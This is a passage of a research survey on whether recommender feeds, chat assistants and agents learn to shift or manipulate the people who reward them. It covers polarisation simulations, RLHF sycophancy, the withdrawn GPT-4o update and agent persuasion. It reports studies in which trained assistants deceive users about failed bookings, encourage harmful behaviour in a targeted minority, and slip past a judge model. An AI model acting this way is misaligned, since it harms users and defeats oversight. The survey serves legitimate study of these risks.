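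$$\text{posts} \to \text{opinion} \to \text{clicks} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}$$

The recommender system decides which posts to show, and clicks are its utility. Posts can affect clicks directly, when people click on what already suits them, or indirectly, by changing people's opinions and therefore what they click on.

The system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion if its effect on the opinion, taken by itself, makes a difference to its reward. To state this exactly, let $U$ be the clicks that the chosen posts get. Let $U_{O_d}$ be the clicks that the same posts would get from a user who held the opinion that some other posts $d$ would have produced. The incentive exists if, for every best policy $\pi^*$ and given what the system knows when it chooses, some $d$ makes these differ:

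$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{O_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

As an invented example, suppose political posts make users angry. Angry users click on 60% of political posts and calm users on 30%, while everyone clicks on 40% of apolitical posts. The system gets the most clicks by showing political posts, at a rate of 60%. If it showed the same posts but the user stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left them, the rate would drop to 30%. The system therefore gains 30 points by making the user angry. Without that gain, it would show apolitical posts, which get 40%.

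Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. In their recommender example, such a path runs through the user's opinion after seeing the posts, but not through the user's earlier opinion, which the posts cannot change.

An engineer can run this check without knowing any click rates. A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path that is present shows only that some numbers would create it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is. The diagram alone would flag nearly every feed rewarded for clicks, because almost all of them have the path.

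A designer can also remove the system's incentive to change its users. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user doesn't increase the reward. But people also change for their own reasons, and someone who became interested in politics would keep getting the feed that suited them before.

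### A simulated feed that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the path check to feeds trained by reinforcement learning, then trained a small one to see what it would do. Their diagram covers many steps and includes a hidden variable for the user's preferences, because recorded clicks do not fully reveal them. For example, two students might both click on three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. The system records the same clicks for both, but the student interested in politics is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Recommendations can affect these hidden preferences, which in turn affect later clicks, so the path exists.

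User tampering is learnable when a system could raise its expected reward by affecting the user's preferences. A system exploits tampering when its trained policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. A claim that a deployed system exploits tampering needs this comparison.

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it gets a reward of 1 for every click. The users are sets of click probabilities:

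| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random polarisation factor $p$, which averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist does not react. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on a finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75 so that no user would end up clicking on nearly everything.

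The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates with experience. It was given the number of posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on, but not the click probabilities. Industry mostly uses a version with neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version because it provably converges on the best policy.

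After training, the recommender ran for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of an episode, which helped it identify the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and showed the centrist user the kind of posts they already liked. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5% of the rest.

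Much of this follows from how the researchers designed the users. Suppose the recommender has already identified the strong left user. Thirty left-wing posts get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. One right-wing post followed by 29 left-wing ones gets 0.1 + 29 × 0.4*p*, where *p* is the factor by which each right-wing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one. That total exceeds 12 only if *p* is above about 1.026. If *p* is 1.1, showing seven right-wing posts first brings the click probability up to the cap and raises the total to about 18. If *p* is 1.02, no number of right-wing posts brings the total above 12. Kasirzadeh and Evans specify only that *p* averages more than 1. If seeing the other side's posts softened people's views instead, the strategy would lose clicks and training would not favor it.

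However, the recommender learned this strategy rather than having it built in. Unlike the Berkeley car, it had no model of the people it dealt with, but it still learned to show them a run of unwelcome posts that would increase its reward later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler policy, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has done best. It earned a similar total reward, yet repeated training runs produced the tampering policy every time. They see this as a further reason to worry, since the less harmful policy was nearly as good. But the simpler policy also involves some tampering. About a third of its random posts come from the opposing side, which polarises partisan users a little and then increases the policy's reward.

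This is an early result with five simple users, and the next studies mostly made the users more realistic. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on the tampering simulation and places users on a continuous political scale. Content can pull users towards its own position or push them away from it, and users can leave. Sparr deliberately rewards some recommenders for polarising or depolarising users, and says that the thesis does not try to prove that such tampering is happening now. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train their model of users on records of past interactions, so that designers could predict a recommender's effects before releasing it.

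### How selecting the best learner lengthens the horizon

The polarising recommender gave later clicks almost full weight. The outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added can produce far-sighted behaviour even in learners that count only the reward from the present step. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed.

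In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more now and lowers the next reward by a full point, whatever the previous move was. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore always defect. Learners trained without an outer loop almost always did, but those trained with an outer loop and a large population often cooperated.

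The outer loop selects learners by their reward at the end of an interval. A learner that has been cooperating scores well at that point because it benefits from its previous move, so the outer loop copies it. This can spread far-sighted behaviour even though no learner looks ahead.

Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. When Krueger and colleagues trained single learners by Q-learning, with no weight on future reward, three out of five kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so in its experience cooperation goes together with good rewards.

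The researchers then built a toy news service in which a small neural network predicts what each visitor will click on. Visitors become more interested in any topic the service puts at the top, and types of visitor who like the top article come back more often. Interests and audience therefore shift whatever the network does, and the audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. In 20 trials, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but also made the audience change faster and interests drift further. Better predictions alone might explain some of that, so they compared learners at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners with the outer loop shifted their users more than ordinary learners did. At low accuracy, they shifted users less, perhaps because only strong learners can learn to respond to the incentive.

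Companies also run an outer loop when they test versions of a recommender on live users and keep the one with the best metrics. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists tuning and repeated retraining among the pressures that could push a system towards long-term manipulation. The toy news service supports the mechanism, but it cannot show how strong the effect is on a real platform, because its designers built it so that articles would change their readers. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but failed in the news service.

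### Drift that nobody has to learn

Users can also drift towards extremes when a system only tries to give them what they like now. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user with a separate level of interest, $\mu$, in each of 100 items. The system shows five items at a time, and the user clicks on each with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Clicking on an item changes the user's interest in it by $\delta$, and not clicking changes it by $-\delta$.

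For an item with $\delta$ = 0.01 and an interest of 0.5, the click probability is 62%. Each showing therefore raises the interest by 0.01 × (0.62 − 0.38), or 0.0024, on average. If the interest starts at −0.5, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average. Interest therefore tends to move further from zero in whichever direction it started.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. One chose items at random. Two used the standard learning algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling, which learn what users like by trying different items. One was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five items with the highest interest. The last was given every item's $\delta$ and showed the five that would change the user fastest. All except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

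The recommender that knew only the user's current interests has a horizon of one step, yet it changed the user faster than either learning algorithm. The recommender that chose by $\delta$ changed the user faster still. Its choices also bring the most clicks in the long run, so in this model a long-horizon objective would speed up a drift that happens anyway. So if a platform's users become more extreme, that does not show that its recommender has learned to make them more extreme.

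The drift again depends partly on an assumption about how a user's interest responds to seeing an item. Jiang and colleagues show that under a different rule, interest settles at a stable level however often the system shows the item. They also point out that real interests are hidden, so anyone looking for this drift on a platform needs a good proxy for them.

Later simulations use richer content but still depend on assumptions about how people react. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023) used 40,000 annotated news articles and found that simulated users quickly received more extreme content as the recommender updated. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 people over 30 steps and finds that the feedback loop weakens when the system occasionally recommends something that differs from a person's opinion,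 though the platform has to balance this against engagement.

### Platforms that train for the long run

Companies have published papers on training recommender systems to optimise for more than the next click. In 2019, YouTube described a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that live tests changed watch time by less than one per cent, and that each test added a component to an existing system instead of replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week live test of a model trained on long-term value. Its users had more engagement time per session than users of a production model that optimised immediate engagement.

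Later tests were much larger. In late 2024, Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tried a reinforcement learning system on 20% of the users of its short-video feed. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, rose by 0.021%. The company considers that retention gain highly significant at its scale. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared a policy trained on the value of a whole session with one that looked only one step ahead. Users watched 8.85% more videos under the session policy.

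Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has trained directly for return visits. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited saved posts rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the company's ideal objective as

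$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

where $R_t$ is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set time after recommendation $t$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Return visits are too rare and too late to train on directly, so the engineers looked for earlier behaviour that predicts them. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks and looked for what preceded a change to at least three days a week. About 4% of these people made that change. Saving posts and following long chains of related posts, which Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors. The company has deployed rewards based on these findings in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications.

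An objective like this gives a higher reward for a frequent user than for an occasional one, and under Theorem 1 that kind of difference creates an incentive to shift users. But people may come back more often because the service has become more useful to them. Wang and colleagues also count it against a recommendation when people open a post and leave within a second, whereas an objective based only on clicks would reward it. They acknowledge that their analysis of which behaviours predict a return is observational, so encouraging those behaviours may not bring people back.

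When watch time or return visits rise, a recommender system may have found more of what its users already wanted, or it may have changed what they want. A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how hard it is to tell which happened. Reminders to go to sleep increased late-night use, and the effect lasted for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes this to the recommender, which had rarely shown certain users one category of content and so had little data on whether they liked it. Their responses to the reminders supplied that data, and the recommender changed their feeds accordingly. If this is right, the recommender increased late-night use by discovering an existing taste, not by creating a new one.

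### What happens when researchers change the feed

The strongest evidence on beliefs comes from experiments that change the feeds of real users. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises several experiments, published in 2023, that were run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Users who got posts in chronological order spent less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content, but more political and untrustworthy content. Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users less like-minded political content and found no evidence that the users' beliefs became more or less polarised.

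These results, and older work that Jiang and colleagues cite, count against the view that feeds have large, quick effects on political attitudes. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) separated the effect of Facebook's algorithm from that of its users' choices, and found that the choices did more to create echo chambers. Jiang and colleagues also cite studies that found little sign of filter bubbles in online news. A sceptic can add that most of the gains platforms report from long-horizon training are small, often well under two per cent, which hardly suggests that companies have found a powerful way to influence people.

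Some experiments outside the platforms do find effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that varied how a ranking worked. Combining personalisation with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarised and led it to consume more ideologically extreme content. Because the researchers controlled the ranking, they could identify the cause, but such an experiment leaves out the years of habits, the friends and the other news sources that people have in ordinary life.

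The null results are also consistent with slow changes. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the item with $\delta$ = 0.01 has an initial click probability of 62%. If we ignore chance variation, that rises to about 64% after 30 showings and 87% after 300. An experiment that stopped after 30 showings would have to detect a difference of two percentage points, and might well miss it.

The participants had also used the old feed for a long time before the experiments began. Replacing it for a while measures how quickly any earlier influence fades, which may take much longer than it took to build up. Changing one person's feed also doesn't change their friends' feeds or the incentives of the people who write posts, so the experiments would have trouble detecting an influence that works through a whole community.

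None of this is evidence that slow shifts exist, and neither is a null result. A better objection to relying on these experiments is that they measured political attitudes, while the platforms' objectives reward watching, saving and coming back. A system with such an objective scores higher when users form a stronger habit or develop a taste for longer sessions, whether or not their politics change.

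The experiments also compare one feed with another, so they do not show whether a recommender learned to exploit its influence. Finding out would require comparing its policy with one trained where influence was impossible. Outsiders cannot do this because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out, almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, partly to stop people from gaming them. The companies could come much closer to making this comparison. The test in *RecoMind* already divided 40 million people between a policy that looks ahead and one that does not. Surveying a sample of each group about their beliefs and preferences, before the test and long after it, would help to show whether the extra videos came from better guesses about the users or from changes in them.

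## Do assistants trained on approval learn to influence the people who judge them?

A recommender's reward usually comes from what a user does, such as watching a video or coming back the next day. A chat assistant's reward comes largely from what someone thinks of its answers. Engineers start with a large language model, which has learned to predict text, and then improve it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the usual procedure, which comes down to a loop:

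1. The assistant gets a prompt and writes answers to it.
2. A person scores the answers, or a preference model does. A preference model is a second model that has learned from people's past judgements to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. Training makes the answers that scored well more likely and the others less likely, and the loop starts again.

Companies now add other signals, including material generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

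An assistant trained on approval influences the same person who scores it, whereas the driver who brakes for a merging robot car has no say in the car's score. Anything that makes the person judging the assistant more approving raises its reward directly, whether it is a better answer, a compliment or a falsehood the person can't check.

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery from an assistant sycophancy. It can raise the reward in two ways, and the evidence for them is very different. In the first, a user might rate an honest answer 6 out of 10 and a flattering one 8. Training on ratings of single answers then favours flattery, even if the user forgets the compliment within an hour.

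Now suppose the user rates an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 7, but rates every honest answer 9 after being flattered once. Three honest answers earn 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, while one flattering answer followed by two honest ones earns 7 + 9 + 9 = 25. Flattery raises the total only because it has made the user a more lenient judge, which is user tampering. The total is higher only if the objective counts at least three answers, so a system trained on one answer at a time is not rewarded for the tampering.

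### Training on thumbs from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can produce in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small assistant, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from its users instead of paid annotators. Other language models played the users. The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble and generated about 128,000 opening situations for them.

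| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approves of support for it | Encourage it, and even advise on how to carry it out |
| Booking help | Asks for a ticket, can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about an error | Claim the booking went through, suggest not travelling, or carry on as if no error had occurred |
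| Advice on an action | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gives higher ratings after a good experience with it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead more often |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question and approves of agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from single conversations marked good or bad. They chose it because companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free but seldom get a user's comparison of two answers to the same prompt. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users, the software kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and KTO made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The next round used the updated assistant.

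The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This outcome was not obvious beforehand. The assistant had already been through safety training and, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions, behaved well at the start. KTO also finds new behaviour only through random variation in what the assistant writes.

Three of the four settings reward the assistant for what the user thinks of the current exchange. In therapy talk and political questions, the user hears what they wanted to hear. In booking help, the user approves because they believe something false. Only the advice setting lets the assistant earn a higher rating later by changing the user. The first reply affects whether the user goes ahead, and a user who enjoyed the result rates the next reply more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but it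 does show that ordinary training can find such a two-step strategy when one exists.

The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, where theory suggests that lasting influence should earn more reward. This did not cause significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They attributed the result to unstable training, so the experiment doesn't settle how a long horizon affects assistants.

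### Singling out two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug habit don't want to be encouraged to continue it, so it matters what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users approved of encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users approved of sound advice, and their descriptions implied that they were independent.

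When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the user descriptions contained no hint of gullibility and the two groups differed in some other way.

Such a small group is enough because an assistant can gain approval by treating its members differently. If 98 users approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement, giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, but an assistant that tells the users apart can earn all 100. The gain is small, but nothing in the objective offsets it. The polarising feed of Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly used its early recommendations to identify the type of user.

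Using paid annotators offers some protection against this influence. An assistant normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can reward only tricks that work on annotators in general. The assistant has much more information about a user, from the user's own words and from any memory of earlier conversations. A company that switches from annotators' judgements to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore makes it possible for training to reward tricks tailored to individual users.

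Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained assistants often scored no worse than the original model, even when every simulated user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, there was no difference from the original. Few of the standard prompts in these tests resemble the cues that trigger the behaviour.

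### Safety training and judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed conversations from standard safety datasets into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the assistants' results on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed the remedy worked.

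The other remedy was a veto by a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and threw out those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, however much the user liked them. One version gave the model a plain instruction, another gave it a written set of principles, a third used a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off, and a fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

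In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but as a side effect the assistant began talking users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder for users to detect, because they might never suspect the weather advice but would soon discover a missing ticket.

The judge failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it detected and removed most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that got through. In booking help and advice on actions, the judge often didn't detect the manipulation. A better judge would help more with the second problem than with the first, because any cut-off still lets some borderline cases through.

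Williams and colleagues also had an assistant write out its reasoning privately before answering, although its training had not used written reasoning. The assistant almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers are cautious about treating this as evidence of a plan to manipulate, because earlier work has found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer. For developers, the practical problem is that having an assistant reason before it answers doesn't necessarily prevent harmful advice.

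### How far simulated users can be trusted

The researchers designed the users in these experiments, and the simulated clients in therapy talk approved of encouragement because they were instructed to. The study shows that a model trained on feedback will learn to exploit such a weakness in it, but not how many real people have that weakness. The finding about the 2% makes this less of a problem, because the concern applies even if only a small minority of real users reward bad advice.

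The assistants are small and old by the standards of 2026. The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest at 27 billion parameters, so they were not specific to Llama. These experiments can't show whether the harms would appear as easily in a current assistant, after much more safety training.

Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues that offers some support. In it, RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, but the evaluators were real people, and the models had less information about them than they would have about a user who talks about their life.

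### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally ran something like this experiment. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that reached all users by 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

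OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

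An assistant trained on two combined reward signals can learn to flatter users even if nobody wants it to. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 5 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer gets 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6, so training favors honesty. With 60%, they get 6.8 and 7.2, so training favors flattery, although neither signal's scores have changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

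The checks before release also depended partly on approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, and their ratings and usage looked good. So did the automated tests, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, and it selected for approval a second time.

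OpenAI's account is the best public evidence that approval can make a deployed assistant more sycophantic, but it is a company's early assessment of its own failure. OpenAI made several changes at once, including to memory and the freshness of the training data, and reported no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery that pleased people at the time is enough to explain the episode, which involved no lasting change in anyone.

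### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each of these.

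One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human graders, over 95% of the grades were within one level of the human grade. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, for example when the assistant confirmed a delusion. The other two kinds each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be about 76,000.

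The rates depended heavily on the subject. Counting moderate cases as well, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Often a user brought up a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the assistant emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. The assistant seldom invented falsehoods itself. Across all conversations, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their values. The true figures are probably higher, because users who regret taking the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

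To find out whether users approved, the researchers examined over 500,000 conversations from roughly the previous year that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share was lower than average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and many of these conversations contained expressions of regret. The share was higher than average when users had come to believe something false.

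That split affects whether users' ratings can correct the problem. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message the assistant drafted can give it a low rating, but someone who now believes in a plot against them has no reason to complain, because they think the assistant was right. Scoring by a person's final state has a similar problem, except that here the approval comes from real people.

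The ratings are limited evidence because each applies to a whole conversation, only some users leave one, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask an assistant about their love life may also give a thumbs-up more readily than people whose code doesn't run, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects.

### Does a preference model pass the incentive on?

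If users approve of disempowering answers and companies train assistants directly on users' ratings, the assistants could become more disempowering. Some assistants are instead trained on scores from a preference model, in which case the effect depends on which answers that model rewards.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-*N* sampling, in which the assistant writes *N* answers to the same prompt and a preference model selects the one it scores highest. A larger *N* selects more strongly for answers that score well, so the researchers looked at how the winning answers changed as *N* grew. They sampled 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 invented prompts chosen to draw out disempowering answers. The scorer was a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they added two artificial scorers, one that always chose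 a disempowering answer if it could and one that always avoided them.

To see what the test can detect, suppose one answer in ten is disempowering. A set of 32 answers will then include at least one disempowering answer about 97% of the time, so a scorer that always ranked such answers first would raise the share of disempowering winners from 10% to about 97%. A scorer that always ranked them last would cut the share to almost zero, and one whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would leave it at 10%. The standard preference model was close to the last case, since choosing from more answers didn't change the rate of disempowerment much.

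Users' thumbs ratings favoured disempowering conversations, but the preference model's scores did not favour them to a comparable degree. The simple story therefore fails at its middle step, at least for this preference model. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the main reward signal had kept sycophancy down until other changes weakened its influence. User approval and a preference model built with honesty in mind are different incentives, and user approval is the riskier one to train on.

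Indifference is a weak safeguard, though, because a scorer like this one will not train out disempowering answers that an assistant already gives for other reasons. Choosing the best of 32 answers is also a weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning, which can move an assistant over many rounds towards answers it would almost never have written at the start. The grader was also noisy, and sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best". Finally, the test scores each answer by itself, so it does not measure whether an assistant could gain later by changing the user now.

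### What flattery does to the person

The remaining evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decided how the assistant would behave. These experiments can therefore measure how flattery affects people, but not whether training produces it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 leading models with human respondents. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than the humans did. When readers of a Reddit forum had voted that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

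They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got affirmation rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on them.

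A single conversation can therefore both change someone's judgement and raise the assistant's score. Cheng and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from the criticism in the other group, because they didn't include a neutral assistant. They left it out because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one of the paper's studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. After one conversation, those with the flattering assistant blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. But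 they are a reason to expect smaller effects when a flattering assistant is compared with a neutral one than when it is compared with a critical one.

Of these studies, their main trial comes closest to testing for lasting change. For three weeks, 1,364 people either had no assistant or talked every other day about personal matters with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The researchers reset the chat history after each conversation, so the assistant could not adapt to a person from one conversation to the next, and any trend over the weeks had to come from the participants.

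People with the flattering assistant felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the feeling grew faster. Their preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the assistant was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. They were a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. These effects are all small, but they are changes in what people look for and how they judge the other people in their lives, which is closer to a shift in preferences than anything the driving experiments produced.

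The change in users only partly resembled the example where one compliment raises every later score. Only the rating for feeling understood rose from session to session. Participants rated the flattering assistant as more helpful than the others throughout, but that rating did not rise, and it is probably closer to what a thumbs-up records. When another 500 people tried all three assistants side by side, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. Flattery clearly wins immediate approval, but there is little evidence that it also makes people more approving later, and no experiment here has shown a real assistant learning to exploit such a change.

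The choice of objective could change that. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but people in the three-week trial did not tire of it. A measure of their satisfaction with the assistant would have rewarded the flattery throughout the trial and missed the drop in their satisfaction with everyone else.

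## Do AI agents influence people as a means to other goals?

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, sending messages or running code. Many goals that companies give agents depend on another person doing something. A sales agent needs a customer to buy, a negotiating agent needs the other side to accept, and a coding agent may need a project's owner to approve its changes. These agents are closer to the merging car than to the feed and the chat assistant, which are rewarded for the user's reaction itself. The car needed the driver to brake only so that it could reach the next lane.

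When the car moves across, it changes the driver's situation so that braking is the best response. An agent that only exchanges messages can rarely change a person's situation like this, so it has to change what the person believes about the situation.

Suppose an agent earns 5 points for selling a used laptop and nothing otherwise. To the buyer, the laptop is worth 10 more than its price if it is sound and 10 less if it is faulty. A buyer who thinks it is sound with probability $q$ expects to gain

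$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

and buys only if $q$ is above 0.5. This laptop has a history of overheating, and anyone who knew that would put $q$ at 0.2. If the agent mentions the overheating, the buyer expects to lose 6 and declines. If the agent talks about the battery instead, $q$ stays at 0.7, the buyer expects to gain 4 and pays. The agent gets its 5 points for a sale that an informed buyer would have refused.

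The numbers are invented, but this example has the same structure as the merge, with the buyer's beliefs in place of the driver's speed. If the laptop had a clean record, the same objective would reward the agent for proving that to the buyer, so an incentive to influence someone is not always an incentive to mislead them.

To find out whether real agents behave like this, researchers measure three things. Ability is how far a system can move people's beliefs when it tries. Propensity is how often, and by what means, it tries without being told to. Response to incentives is whether it tries harder when success would earn a larger reward. A system could be very persuasive on request and never try otherwise, so researchers can infer little about what an agent will do from its ability alone.

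### AI systems against champion debaters

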